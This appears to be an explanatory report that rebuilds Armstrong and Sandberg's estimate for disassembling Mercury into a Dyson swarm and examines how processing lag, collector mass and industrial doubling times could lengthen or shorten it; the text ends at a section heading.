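# What could stretch the disassembly of Mercury from years to centuries

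## The 31-year estimate and how its arithmetic works

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical set of collectors, either mirrors or solar panels, that orbit a star independently and together gather much of its light. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly all of which escapes into space, and a swarm would turn a large share of that into usable power. Building the collectors would take an enormous amount of raw material. Mercury, the smallest planet and the closest to the Sun, is the usual candidate to supply it. In the best-known version of the plan, self-replicating machines take the whole planet apart.

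Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a common claim in AI commentary that the world will have nanotechnology, Dyson swarms and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light a few years after AI systems take over AI research. The essay argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become but rarely about how hard such things are to build.

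*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that disassembling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, counted from the moment when one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet starts to power the work. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations if intelligent life is likely and can spread. They argued that a civilisation like ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach using only about six hours of the Sun's output, which it would collect with a swarm of solar collectors built from Mercury's material. Their argument would hold about as well if disassembly took thirty thousand years, because that is still tiny beside the billions of years that other civilisations may have had. A forecast of the decades after advanced AI depends far more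 on the accuracy of the 31-year figure.

### Mercury, the swarm and the loop between them

The European Space Agency (ESA) lists Mercury's mass as 3.302 × 10²³ kilograms, about an eighteenth of Earth's, its equatorial radius as 2,440 kilometres and its escape velocity as 4.3 kilometres per second. The radius implies a surface area of about 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres (own arithmetic, the label used here for every calculation not taken from a source).

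A kilogram that leaves Mercury's surface at escape velocity, just fast enough never to fall back, carries about 9 megajoules of kinetic energy, or 2.5 kilowatt-hours. Later kilograms need less energy because the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks. Armstrong and Sandberg put Mercury's binding energy, the energy needed to pull the whole planet apart against its own gravity, at 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules. That averages 5.5 megajoules per kilogram and equals about 80 minutes of the Sun's entire output (own arithmetic).

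EclipseWise's *Mercury Fact Sheet* gives the mean sunlight at Mercury as 9,127 watts per square metre, 6.7 times the value at Earth. Because the orbit is far from circular, the figure ranges from about 6,300 watts per square metre at the farthest point from the Sun to 14,500 at the nearest, according to Kasaba's *Mercury Quantities*, a table from the Japanese space agency. The whole planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and at that rate collecting its binding energy would take some 330,000 years, even with no losses (own arithmetic). Any schedule measured in decades therefore needs collectors with a far larger area than the planet's, and they would have to be built from Mercury itself, the only material at hand.

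The process therefore works as a loop. The YouTube channel Rational Animations, whose retelling of the paper has brought the idea to many people, explains that machines mine material, send it into orbit and turn it into collectors, which then power more mining. The channel also notes that if the loop does not sustain itself, or if growth falls well short of exponential, the work stalls or takes too long to be of interest.

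The finished swarm in the paper has the area of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's mean distance, 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that half of Mercury's mass becomes reflecting surface, which gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre. A sheet of solid iron with that areal density would be half a millimetre thick. They call this ample, and expect a real collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of stiffer struts. Mirrors would concentrate the light on heat engines or solar cells, and some of the power would be beamed back to Mercury.

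The blogger thequantummilkman notes in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that Armstrong and Sandberg derived the collector's density from the available mass, not from a collector design. They spread half of Mercury over the sphere, so 3.92 kilograms per square metre is the heaviest collector that Mercury can supply for a complete swarm. The density also affects the timetable because it sets how much mass the launchers must lift for each new square metre.

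### What Armstrong and Sandberg assumed

Armstrong and Sandberg use a method called exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build, without claiming to know the date or the exact design. They admit that checking a design against physics is much easier than judging when or whether anyone could build it. To address the harder question, they assume that people will eventually be able to do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Since living things copy themselves, the first assumption implies that people will eventually be able to build self-replicating machines. The second removes the need for human labour. They cite NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory and expect later generations to improve on it. They describe these technologies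 as plausible "over the next few millennia", so the 31 years are a building time that starts once the machines exist.

Epoch AI calls the paper a striking example of the method and defends the method by citing past successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years ahead of time. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these cases because they came true. It also claims only that the method can show that a plausible engineering route exists, given enough resources. Unlike Tsiolkovsky's equation, which didn't cover how long a rocket programme would take, the Mercury estimate includes a duration, and that figure has to be judged by its inputs.

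There are five of them:

- Collectors turn one third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, after concentration, conversion and the beam back to Mercury.
- The initial power source is an array of solar panels of 1 square kilometre, built on Mercury.
- One tenth of the available energy lifts material into space, for instance with mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers). The other nine tenths go into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or are lost.
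- Turning lifted material into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Allotting a tenth of the energy to lifting leaves a fair margin. If lifting takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, 81 megajoules per kilogram remain for everything else. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy of chemical bonds at less than a megajoule per mole, which for iron would be at most 18 megajoules per kilogram (own arithmetic). The five years are also long compared with their chosen yardstick, Mercury's 88-day orbit.

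With these inputs, the available power rises in five-year steps that smooth out into steady exponential growth. Disassembling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

The paper lists several caveats. Later collectors have fewer orbits to choose from, because they must fit in among the earlier ones. The outer layers hold less iron than the core, so either more of the early material is waste or the early collectors must contain less iron. Near the end, little of Mercury's gravity remains to overcome, and chemical processing takes a larger share of the energy. The hot core is also a problem, although its heat might be useful. The paper nevertheless concludes that "the details turn out to be not all that important", because as long as the loop works, exponential growth finishes the swarm within a few rounds. It also argues that a major government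 could plausibly set up a small mine on Mercury today and have a factory in orbit turn the output into collectors. This would be very expensive and is unlikely to be tried, but the paper finds no fundamental technological barrier to it, and the proposed scheme is a fully automated version of the same thing.

### Rebuilding the model

Armstrong and Sandberg list their inputs and plot the results but do not print the equation behind the curves. The inputs are enough to reconstruct one, and all the arithmetic in the reconstruction is this report's own.

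The Sun's output spread over the swarm's sphere is about 9,030 watts per square metre, slightly below the fact-sheet value, so the first square kilometre of collector receives 9 gigawatts and delivers 3. A tenth of the delivered power, 300 megawatts, goes into lifting material. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, that lifts 33 kilograms every second, or a little over a million tonnes a year. Half of this material is usable, enough to make about 135 square kilometres of collector at 3.92 kilograms per square metre.

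So one square kilometre pays for 135 more in a year. Call this number k. Written out, it is

k = (sunlight × collector efficiency × lifting share × usable fraction × seconds per year) ÷ (escape energy × areal density)

k = (9,030 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 3.16 × 10⁷) ÷ (9 × 10⁶ × 3.92) ≈ 135 per year

In this model, a collector takes 365/135, or 2.7, days to gather as much energy as its production used, including chemistry and losses. If new collectors could start work as soon as their material left the ground, the swarm would double about every two days and Mercury would be gone within months.

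The five-year wait prevents that. Collectors that switch on today consist of material that left Mercury five years ago, and the power for lifting it came from the collectors at work back then. If A(t) is the collector area at work in year t, then

dA/dt = k · A(t − 5)

Mathematicians call this a delay equation: the rate of growth depends on the size of the system at an earlier time. After a bumpy start its solution settles into steady exponential growth at some rate r. To find r, suppose that A grows as exp(rt) and substitute. The area five years ago was smaller than today's by a factor exp(−5r), so

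r = k · exp(−5r)

Solving this by trial gives r ≈ 0.98 per year. As a check, exp(−4.92) is 0.0073, and 135 times that is 0.985. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, which is 0.70 years, or about eight and a half months.

The full course of events, from the first square kilometre on, looks like this. The last column counts everything lifted, the unusable half included.

| Year | Collector area at work (km²) | Power (watts) | Share of Mercury lifted |
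|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ | 0 |
| 10 | 676 | 2 × 10¹² | about 5 parts in a trillion |
| 15 | 230,000 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | about 1 part in a billion |
| 20 | 52 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00002% |
| 25 | 9 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
| 35 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 51% |
| 35.6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁴ | 100% |

Nothing changes for the first five years because the first batch of material is still being processed. By year 30 of the 31-year project, 99.6% of Mercury is still there.

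In the rebuilt calculation, disassembly takes 35.6 years if removing each kilogram requires 9 megajoules. If the energy per kilogram falls as the planet shrinks, as it would for a ball of uniform density, disassembly takes 35.2 years. Both results are about four years longer than the published 31 years and 85 days. As in the published estimate, about 98% of the mass leaves in the last four years.

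Without the original code, nobody can be certain what causes the four-year gap, but doubling k would close it.

That would be the case if the launchers had to lift only the usable half of the material. Disassembly would then finish in between 30.9 and 31.5 years, a range that includes the published figure. This is a guess about the original calculation, and the paper's description of taking Mercury "completely" apart is evidence against it.

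The last row of the table shows that when the final kilogram leaves Mercury, the working collectors have less than 1% of the complete swarm's area, because the rest of the material is still in its five-year wait. On the paper's own assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years, but the complete swarm isn't working until around year 36. In the rebuild, the swarm is complete and working at about year 41.

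### The five years are a lag

Getting from 1 square kilometre to 4.21 × 10²² square metres takes about 55 doublings. At five years each, that would take about 276 years, nine times the published figure (own arithmetic), so the five years in the estimate cannot be the doubling time of the machinery. Forum discussions often recall it that way, and the wording of Rational Animations, in which power increases exponentially "every 5 year cycle", is easy to misread the same way.

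The system can double every eight and a half months despite the five-year wait because launches never pause. Over five years, one square kilometre of working collector supplies the energy for 675 more, which start work one after another, each after its own five-year wait. In steady growth, the material in processing would make about 136 times the area already at work. The working area therefore grows about 137-fold every five years, a little over seven doublings.

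The model's doubling time is already close to eight months, so reducing it to six would shorten the growth period by about a third. People who mistake the doubling time for five years often assume that advanced machines could double in six months, and so divide the 31-year estimate by ten. Faster machinery may well be possible, but a tenfold saving would need a doubling time of under a month. The paper gives no reason to expect that, so the case for it has to rest on evidence about machinery.

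### Which details matter

The same equation can be used to test the claim that the details are unimportant (own arithmetic again). Halving k, whether through worse collectors or a smaller share of energy for lifting, moves the finish from about 36 years to 41. Cutting k to a tenth moves it to 59. The starting array matters even less. Panels on the ground spend half of Mercury's 176-day solar day in darkness, which the published inputs ignore. If that halves the first array's output, the project slips by one doubling time, about eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg are right about inputs of this kind, because an exponential process turns a large error in efficiency or starting size into a modest error in the finish date.

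Doubling the lag from five years to ten would move the finish to about 63 years, because the completion time is roughly proportional to the lag. The lag is also the least supported input. The paper compares it with Mercury's orbital period but doesn't describe the factories that would do the processing.

The calculation leaves out those factories. In the rebuild, the launchers start by lifting 33 kilograms a second and end by lifting about 10¹⁶, an increase of more than three hundred trillion times, and the model assumes that the added capacity takes no material, energy or time to build. It assumes the same for the diggers, the refineries, the plants that make collectors and the receivers for the beamed power. A real system would have to use part of each year's output to copy this equipment. If a square metre of collector needed its own weight in machinery, the launchers would have to lift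 twice the usable mass for it and k would halve. That alone would be bearable, but the time needed to build the machinery is a bigger problem because it adds to the lag.

The model also leaves out any parts or elements that Mercury cannot supply and that someone must bring from elsewhere. It assumes that collectors never wear out, that no batch is faulty, and that digging keeps pace with the available power however deep the pit. The paper discusses the heat of the core as a problem, but not whether the machines on the surface could survive the waste heat from the beamed power. Both thequantummilkman and a commenter under the Rational Animations script raise this objection.

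At least one omission, that of solar panels on Mercury's surface, makes the estimate too slow. thequantummilkman remarks that the published curve takes more than a decade to reach the power such panels could provide, and suspects that something is missing. The post's figure for that power, 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, looks too low, since multiplying the planet's cross-section by the intensity of sunlight there gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷. With the higher figure, the swarm in the rebuild still needs about 18 years to match a Mercury covered in panels of the same efficiency (own arithmetic). Builders could save a good part of those years by spreading panels over the ground first, which would need no launch and perhaps a much shorter wait.

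A faster start can save no more than the early years it replaces, but a problem near the end can add far more time, because nearly all of Mercury's mass is still on the planet at that point. Suppose the loop runs as planned for 30 years and then something stops the power from rising. The machines would have 4 × 10²¹ watts, more than a trillion times their starting power, and 99.6% of Mercury left to lift. At that constant power, lifting the rest would take 140 to 240 years, depending on how much the weakening gravity helps (own arithmetic).

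## Deciding what counts as finished: how much of Mercury must be lifted

If 99.6% of Mercury still has to be lifted in year 30, that is a problem only if someone needs the material. Forecasts often merge three endpoints: removing the whole planet, completing a swarm that catches most of the Sun's light, and building a swarm that catches 1% of it. Armstrong and Sandberg treat the first two as one job, writing that building the swarm means taking Mercury completely apart.

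For many purposes, 1% of a complete swarm would be plenty. If a third of the light it captured became useful power, it would supply about 60 billion times the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity uses today (own arithmetic). It could launch the paper's probes to other galaxies in 25 days, compared with six hours for a complete swarm. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block most of Earth's sunlight, which may be a reason to stop well short of it.

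### Mass is area times areal density

The mass of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun is its areal density times 4.2 × 10²² square metres. The paper's figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre can't be used to calculate how much of Mercury that takes, because Armstrong and Sandberg derived it from Mercury's mass. In practice, they expect a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. If it were iron, it would weigh 7.9 grams per square metre without the struts, about a five-hundredth of the paper's figure (own arithmetic).

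Lighter collectors also save energy, though not quite in proportion to the mass saved, because the first kilograms lifted off the planet take the most energy. For a planet of uniform density, thequantummilkman calculates that removing a small fraction α of the mass takes about (5/3)α of the binding energy. For Mercury, this is 9 megajoules per kilogram. The table uses the full formula (own arithmetic).

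| Finishing line | Mass (kg) | Share of Mercury | Lifting energy (joules) | Time the Sun takes to emit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole planet removed | 3.3 × 10²³ | 100% | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 79 minutes |
| Complete swarm, 3.92 kg/m² | 1.65 × 10²³ | 50% | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 54 minutes |
| Complete swarm, 100 g/m² | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3% | 3.8 × 10²⁸ | 100 seconds |
| Complete swarm, 10 g/m² | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 10 seconds |
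| Complete swarm, 1 g/m² | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.013% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 second |
| 1% swarm, 10 g/m² | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0013% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 seconds |

At 10 grams per square metre, the builders would need to strip about two kilometres of rock from the whole surface. These masses assume that refineries on the ground remove the waste first. If the launchers also lift the unusable half of the rock, as the paper supposes, the masses in the swarm rows double.

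Collectors in orbit also shade one another. If they were scattered at random, collectors with the same total area as the sphere would catch 63% of the light, and catching 90% would take 2.3 times that area (own arithmetic). A swarm meant to catch only 1% of the light would lose almost nothing to shading.

Distance from the Sun matters more, because the area to be covered grows with its square. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) infers from the feedback loop between mining and power that a swarm made from Mercury could be ready in decades, but places it at ten solar radii. A sphere there has only a sixty-ninth of the area of one at Mercury's distance, but sunlight would heat a black sheet there to about 1,500 kelvin (own arithmetic). *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) calculates that a shell at Earth's distance,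 one millimetre thick and as dense as water, would have a mass of 3 × 10²³ kilograms, nearly all of Mercury's. At Mercury's distance, the same shell would take 13% of the planet. The thickness is an illustrative assumption, not based on a collector design.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed such structures in 1960, envisaged a much heavier one, a habitable shell two to three metres thick with the mass of Jupiter. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) cites his estimate that dismantling and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. The paper argues that objecting to the energy required ignores the possibility of a shroud of thin silicon chips, solar panels or carbon nanotubes. Much the same argument applies to the Mercury estimate.

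### How light a collector could be

Solar sails, thin reflecting sheets pushed by sunlight, are the closest thing to a light collector that anyone has flown. *Recent advances in space sailing missions and technology* (Ancona and Kezerashvili, 2024) lists the mass and sail area of each mission. Japan's IKAROS, launched in 2010, weighed 315 kilograms and had a 200-square-metre sail, or about 1.6 kilograms per square metre. LightSail-2 (2019) and NASA's ACS3 (2024) had 156 and 200 grams per square metre. These figures include the whole spacecraft. A complete swarm with the same mass per square metre as the two later craft would take 2 to 2.5% of Mercury's mass (own arithmetic).

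Larger sails can spread the fixed weight of the electronics over more area. Sunjammer, a 1,200-square-metre sail that NASA cancelled, would have weighed 45 kilograms, or 38 grams per square metre. NASA's Solar Cruiser sail was designed with a film 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. The mission did not go ahead, but its team deployed a full quadrant of the sail in a test.

The case for 10 grams per square metre comes from small spacecraft. *BLISS* (2023) proposes craft that weigh about 10 grams, each with a sail just over a metre across. The sail is aluminised Mylar, a plastic film that weighs 2 grams per square metre and is strong enough to handle, cut and fold. Builders on Mercury might have to find a substitute for the plastic. The design makes 10 grams per square metre plausible for a steerable mirror, but it doesn't include equipment to turn concentrated sunlight into power and beam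 it to a planet.

Much thinner films are possible. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) cites earlier work showing that aluminium still reflects at 15 millionths of a millimetre, which is 0.04 grams per square metre. A swarm of such film would weigh very little, but sunlight would blow it away. The paper gives the critical density for the Sun as 1.53 grams per square metre, where the push of sunlight on a perfect reflector facing the Sun exactly balances gravity at any distance where the Sun looks small. A lighter reflector needs ballast or has to turn partly edge-on. A perfectly absorbing sheet receives half the push, so its critical density is about 0.77 grams per square metre (own arithmetic). The table's 1-gram row is therefore close to the least that a collector facing the Sun can weigh.

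Sandberg has since moved towards this limit. In a later online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he had come to prefer swarms of light, statite-style foil, which hovers on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. These swarms would need many orders of magnitude less material, so the biggest asteroids would supply enough and Mercury could stay whole. He also preferred to turn sunlight into heat and then into work, because this uses the whole spectrum.

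The arithmetic supports his claim about the foil. At the critical density, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would weigh 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, which is 0.02% of Mercury and less than 3% of the asteroid belt (own arithmetic, with thequantummilkman's figure for the belt). But the limit of 1.53 grams per square metre includes everything the sheet carries. A hovering foil couldn't support a heat engine of ordinary weight, so the engines would have to orbit separately, and foils tilted to aim light at them would lose some of the light pressure that holds them up.

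McInnes also finds that hovering sheets do not stay in place by themselves. Far from the Sun, gravity and light pressure weaken at the same rate, so a sheet drifts after a small nudge. Closer in, the balance is unstable. A dense cloud can stabilise itself because its sheets shade one another, which makes light pressure fall off faster than gravity, but the outer sheets must then be even lighter to hover in the weaker light. The alternative is to steer the sheets actively.

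Estimated masses for solar cells are much higher. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance. Dividing the mass by the area gives 0.46 kilograms per square metre, or silicon about a fifth of a millimetre thick (own arithmetic). At Mercury's distance, a complete swarm with the same mass per square metre would need 6% of Mercury's mass.

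Peters places his sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun because, as Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports, he concludes that spheres inside Earth's orbit either get too hot to work efficiently or take too much of Earth's sunlight. According to pv magazine, a photovoltaic sphere at Earth's distance would run at about 400 kelvin, with an efficiency limit of 25%. The same heat balance at Mercury's distance gives about 630 kelvin (own arithmetic), and silicon cells lose efficiency as they heat up. But Peters's sphere has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance, and covering it with his silicon would take 1.8 times Mercury's mass. A 1% swarm near Mercury would run cooler than a full sphere there because its collectors can radiate from both faces instead of heating one another, which brings a black sheet down to about 530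 kelvin.

Solar cells may become thinner. Optics & Photonics News' *Toward Utility Scale Solar Power in Space* describes simulated cells with an active layer 3.5 nanometres thick and an output of 157 to 220 watts per gram. If such a cell converted a tenth of the sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, it would weigh less than a gram per square metre (own arithmetic). Most experimental cells of this type are much less efficient than the simulated ones.

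### What adds the weight back

A collector that delivers power needs a mirror, converter, radiator and transmitter. On the paper's assumptions, each square metre of collector at Mercury's distance delivers 3,000 watts. At 10 grams per square metre, these parts together would have to produce 300 watts per gram. The simulated cells alone produce less than that, though presumably in weaker sunlight.

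The radiator may be the hardest part to make lightweight. Up to 6,000 of the 9,000 watts that fall on each square metre become waste heat, and an ideal surface at 600 kelvin radiates about 7,300 watts per square metre into open space. A collector with a heat engine therefore needs a radiator about four-fifths of its own area. If the radiator weighed even 100 grams per square metre, it would add 80 grams to each square metre of collector, eight times the weight of the mirror (own arithmetic). A sheet of solar cells can radiate from its own back and needs no pipes, but the cells must work at the temperature of the sheet.

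Shielding can outweigh the cells too. A design for a solar power satellite made from lunar material, prepared for the Space Studies Institute (SSI), places silicon cells 50 micrometres thick between a 75-micrometre cover and a 50-micrometre backing, both made of fused silica. The silica weighs more than twice as much as the silicon. Without the support wires, the two together weigh about 390 grams per square metre, so a complete swarm would need 5% of Mercury (own arithmetic).

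The mass needed for stiffness is harder to estimate. thequantummilkman asks whether an iron sheet micrometres thick would stay rigid. That depends on the sheet's size and how accurately it has to point. Spinning a sheet can hold it flat without struts. Smaller collectors need less support, but there are more of them to steer. A complete swarm would need 42 quadrillion collectors of one square kilometre each.

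Armstrong and Sandberg do not regard collisions as a major difficulty, since workable orbit designs exist and collectors have ample energy for small corrections. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of such swarms, treats collisions as a more serious problem, because having more collectors, or larger ones, makes them harder to avoid. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* argues that maintaining a large swarm for long may not be possible, because the collectors would need constant guidance to prevent a cascade of collisions. Sunlight pushes a 10-gram reflector with 15% of the force of the Sun's gravity, so light collectors can at least steer without fuel by tilting. McInnes suggests stacking the orbits in parallel planes to keep them from crossing. With the same kind of collectors on random orbits, a 1% swarm would suffer only about one ten-thousandth as many collisions as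 a full swarm (own arithmetic).

Failed collectors need replacing, so the total material needed is more than the mass of the first swarm. If each 10-gram collector lasted 20 years and none were recycled, a century of operation would use five swarms' worth of material, or 0.6% of Mercury's mass.

By these figures, a complete swarm would need between a tenth of a percent and a few percent of Mercury's mass. The low end is based on evidence about mirrors, and a swarm of working power plants would probably need an amount nearer the high end. A swarm of cells as heavy as Peters's, at his distance from the Sun, could use up a planet, but nobody has shown that a swarm near Mercury would need even half of one.

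### What a lighter swarm does to the schedule

If power stopped growing in year 30 of the rebuilt model, perhaps because of waste heat, lifting the material for a complete 10-gram swarm would take about four months, or seven if the waste material were lifted too. Lifting the rest of the planet would take 140 to 240 years (own arithmetic throughout).

The saving is smaller while growth continues unchecked. With 10 grams per square metre in the rebuilt equation, k rises from 135 to about 53,000 per year. The complete swarm is then at work after about 21 years instead of 41, and a 1% swarm after 18 instead of 36. These figures are probably optimistic, because the model still uses 81 megajoules per kilogram for processing, and thin films or pure silicon may need far more. Cutting the density by another factor of ten, to 1 gram per square metre, saves only about four more years. At that density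 the energy for lifting hardly matters, and almost all the remaining time is the five-year processing lag, which the builders must wait through three times in a row before the swarm is complete.

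## How fast the machinery can double

Armstrong and Sandberg's model leaves out the energy, material and time needed to build diggers, refineries and launchers. Several estimates of how quickly a self-copying industry could double range from about two weeks to more than fifty years. None of them is for Mercury, so they need adjusting before use in a timetable.

### What sets a doubling time

The growth rate of the whole system cannot exceed one divided by the energy payback time, which is how long a solar panel takes to produce the energy used to make it. If that takes 30 days, the power supply can grow by at most a thirtieth per day, doubling every 21 days at best, even if all its energy goes into new panels.

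The machines that make the panels have to multiply as well. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has sketched an aluminium smelting cell for a fast-growing economy. It weighs about 200 tonnes and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, so it takes about three months to produce its own weight (own arithmetic). Much of the cell is concrete and firebrick, which take little energy to make, so after only 16 days the metal it has produced embodies more energy than the cell itself. Doubling times are shorter when equipment is light and runs day and night.

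Lags also slow growth, because steel and energy that go into a factory a year before it opens can't make anything else in the meantime. If the economy doubles every two months, it doubles six times in that year, so using a joule a year early sacrifices as much growth as using 64 joules on the last day. The same wait would hardly matter in an economy that doubles every twenty years.

In steady growth all sectors expand at the same rate, since each needs the others' products in roughly fixed proportions. If the steelworks could double every month but the power stations only every year, the extra steel would pile up unused. Builders can give the slow sector a larger share of everything, but new power stations still take power to build. A sector that needs τ years of its own output to duplicate its capacity can't grow faster than 1/τ per year, however much the others supply. This limit applies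 only if builders can't replace the sector's product with something else or bring it in from outside.

### Growth with today's factories

Binder worked out the pace for a whole economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast production could grow once machines do all the work. He used American input-output tables, government statistics that record what every industry buys from every other, together with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If all output goes back into production, the accounts have to satisfy

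x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of 398 sectors, Ax is the material those sectors use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate g. The Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the highest g at which the two sides can balance.

With free labour and plants running round the clock as in wartime, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.85 per year. Replacing the workers with robots at $30,000 each, plus the computers to run them, lowers the rate to 0.79. More expensive mining and fuel and the time it takes to build factories lower it further to 0.59, a doubling every 1.2 years. If every plant ran every hour of every week, that final rate would be 0.95, a doubling about every nine months.

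An economy that grows this fast has a very different mix of output from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that no real economy can switch to this mix at once, because none produces enough of the equipment that makes equipment. In a later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder expects American electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in two.

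The third part of the series lets production methods change but assumes no new ones are invented. Factories without people need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They can also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold before a machine built to last 30 years wore out. Once robot labour is cheap, older methods that used many workers and little machinery become attractive again, so Binder lets the model use recipes from as far back as 1947. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings from removing offices. The limits on how cheaply a machine can be built are an AI system's engineering estimates and are not based on measurements.

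Mercury has no coal or oil, so the most useful comparison is between power sources. For an economy without the buildings and services that only humans need, but otherwise using today's methods, Binder finds a maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year, a doubling in seven months. This figure appears to leave out construction time, since the same setup with fast construction gives 0.88 per year. When he electrifies the economy and powers it entirely with today's solar panels, the maximum falls to 0.48 per year, a doubling every 17 months.

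The solar panels cause the slowdown. Electricity generation takes 0.08 years to pay for itself in today's economy, but 1.57 years if it consists of solar farms. Machine tools take 0.08 years and steel 0.05. A payback time of 1.57 years caps growth at 0.64 per year, and the needs of the other sectors lower it further. In the version that grows at 1.15 per year, making energy free raises the rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

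### Panels designed to copy themselves quickly

Most of the mass of today's solar farms is there to help them survive 25 years of weather. Binder asked how little energy a solar power system would need if it had to last only a year, during which the economy around it doubled several times.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and rolls out over the ground like farm sheeting. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs sunlight in a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. On a sunny site on Earth it would deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and making it would take 4.1 megajoules per square metre. The panel would generate that much energy in little more than a day. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the whole system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used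 to make it. This would fall to 3.4 days if every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

Binder then adds the factories. The faster an economy grows, the younger its machines are on average, so the energy that went into each machine has fewer products to spread over. He represents this by a payback time that rises with the growth rate r:

r × (10.4 + 154r) = 1, with r per day

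The 10.4 is the direct energy, and the 154 comes from adding up the break-even times of the smelters, chip plants, trucks and other equipment. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, which means doubling every 13 days. Construction and processing times increase that to 16 days. Most of the plants in the design take two or three weeks to build, and the hottest take up to five because a furnace lining cracks if it warms up too quickly. Across several versions of the design, with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

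Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite cells are not yet in large-scale use, and the battery depends on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours, but not for a year. AI systems helped design the components and wrote the parts lists for the factories. Still, the result doesn't depend on unusually light factories. Binder calculates that the system would still double in 32 days with the factories and supply chains of the 2017 economy.

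The calculation's main weakness is that it shows only that the power supply could reproduce within weeks, not that an economy could. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He says vehicles, robots and chips need far longer supply chains, might be more of a constraint, and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

### The dispute over chips

Every autonomous digger and self-steering collector needs chips. In the fast-growing economy that Binder models in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres account for only half a percent of output. He writes in his summary that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in his table the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 when robots cost ten times as much and each worker needs ten times the computing.

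The complexity of an industry and the wait for its equipment may limit doubling more than cost does. One of his readers suspected that, for these reasons, doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be hard with current technology, however much money went in. Similarly, Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the supply of lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to become the limit by 2030 and to hold additions to the world's AI computing to perhaps 200 gigawatts a year, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026).

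Binder replied that builders can compensate for long lead times by making the sector bigger, and that chip plants are a small share of total capital even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory. In an economy that doubles every eight and a half months, the energy and materials committed at the start cost 1.3 times as much as they would without the wait. If the doubling time is two weeks, 90 days covers more than six doublings, and the factor is 86 (own arithmetic). Chips that are a trivial expense at the slower pace would then be a large one. Binder assumes that advanced AI could cut the 90 days to 30, which would lower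 the factor from 86 to about 4.

Patel's limit concerns chips for AI data centres. Machines on Mercury might manage with older chip designs that don't need ASML's most advanced equipment, and chips are light enough to ship from Earth for a while.

### Slow at first, then faster

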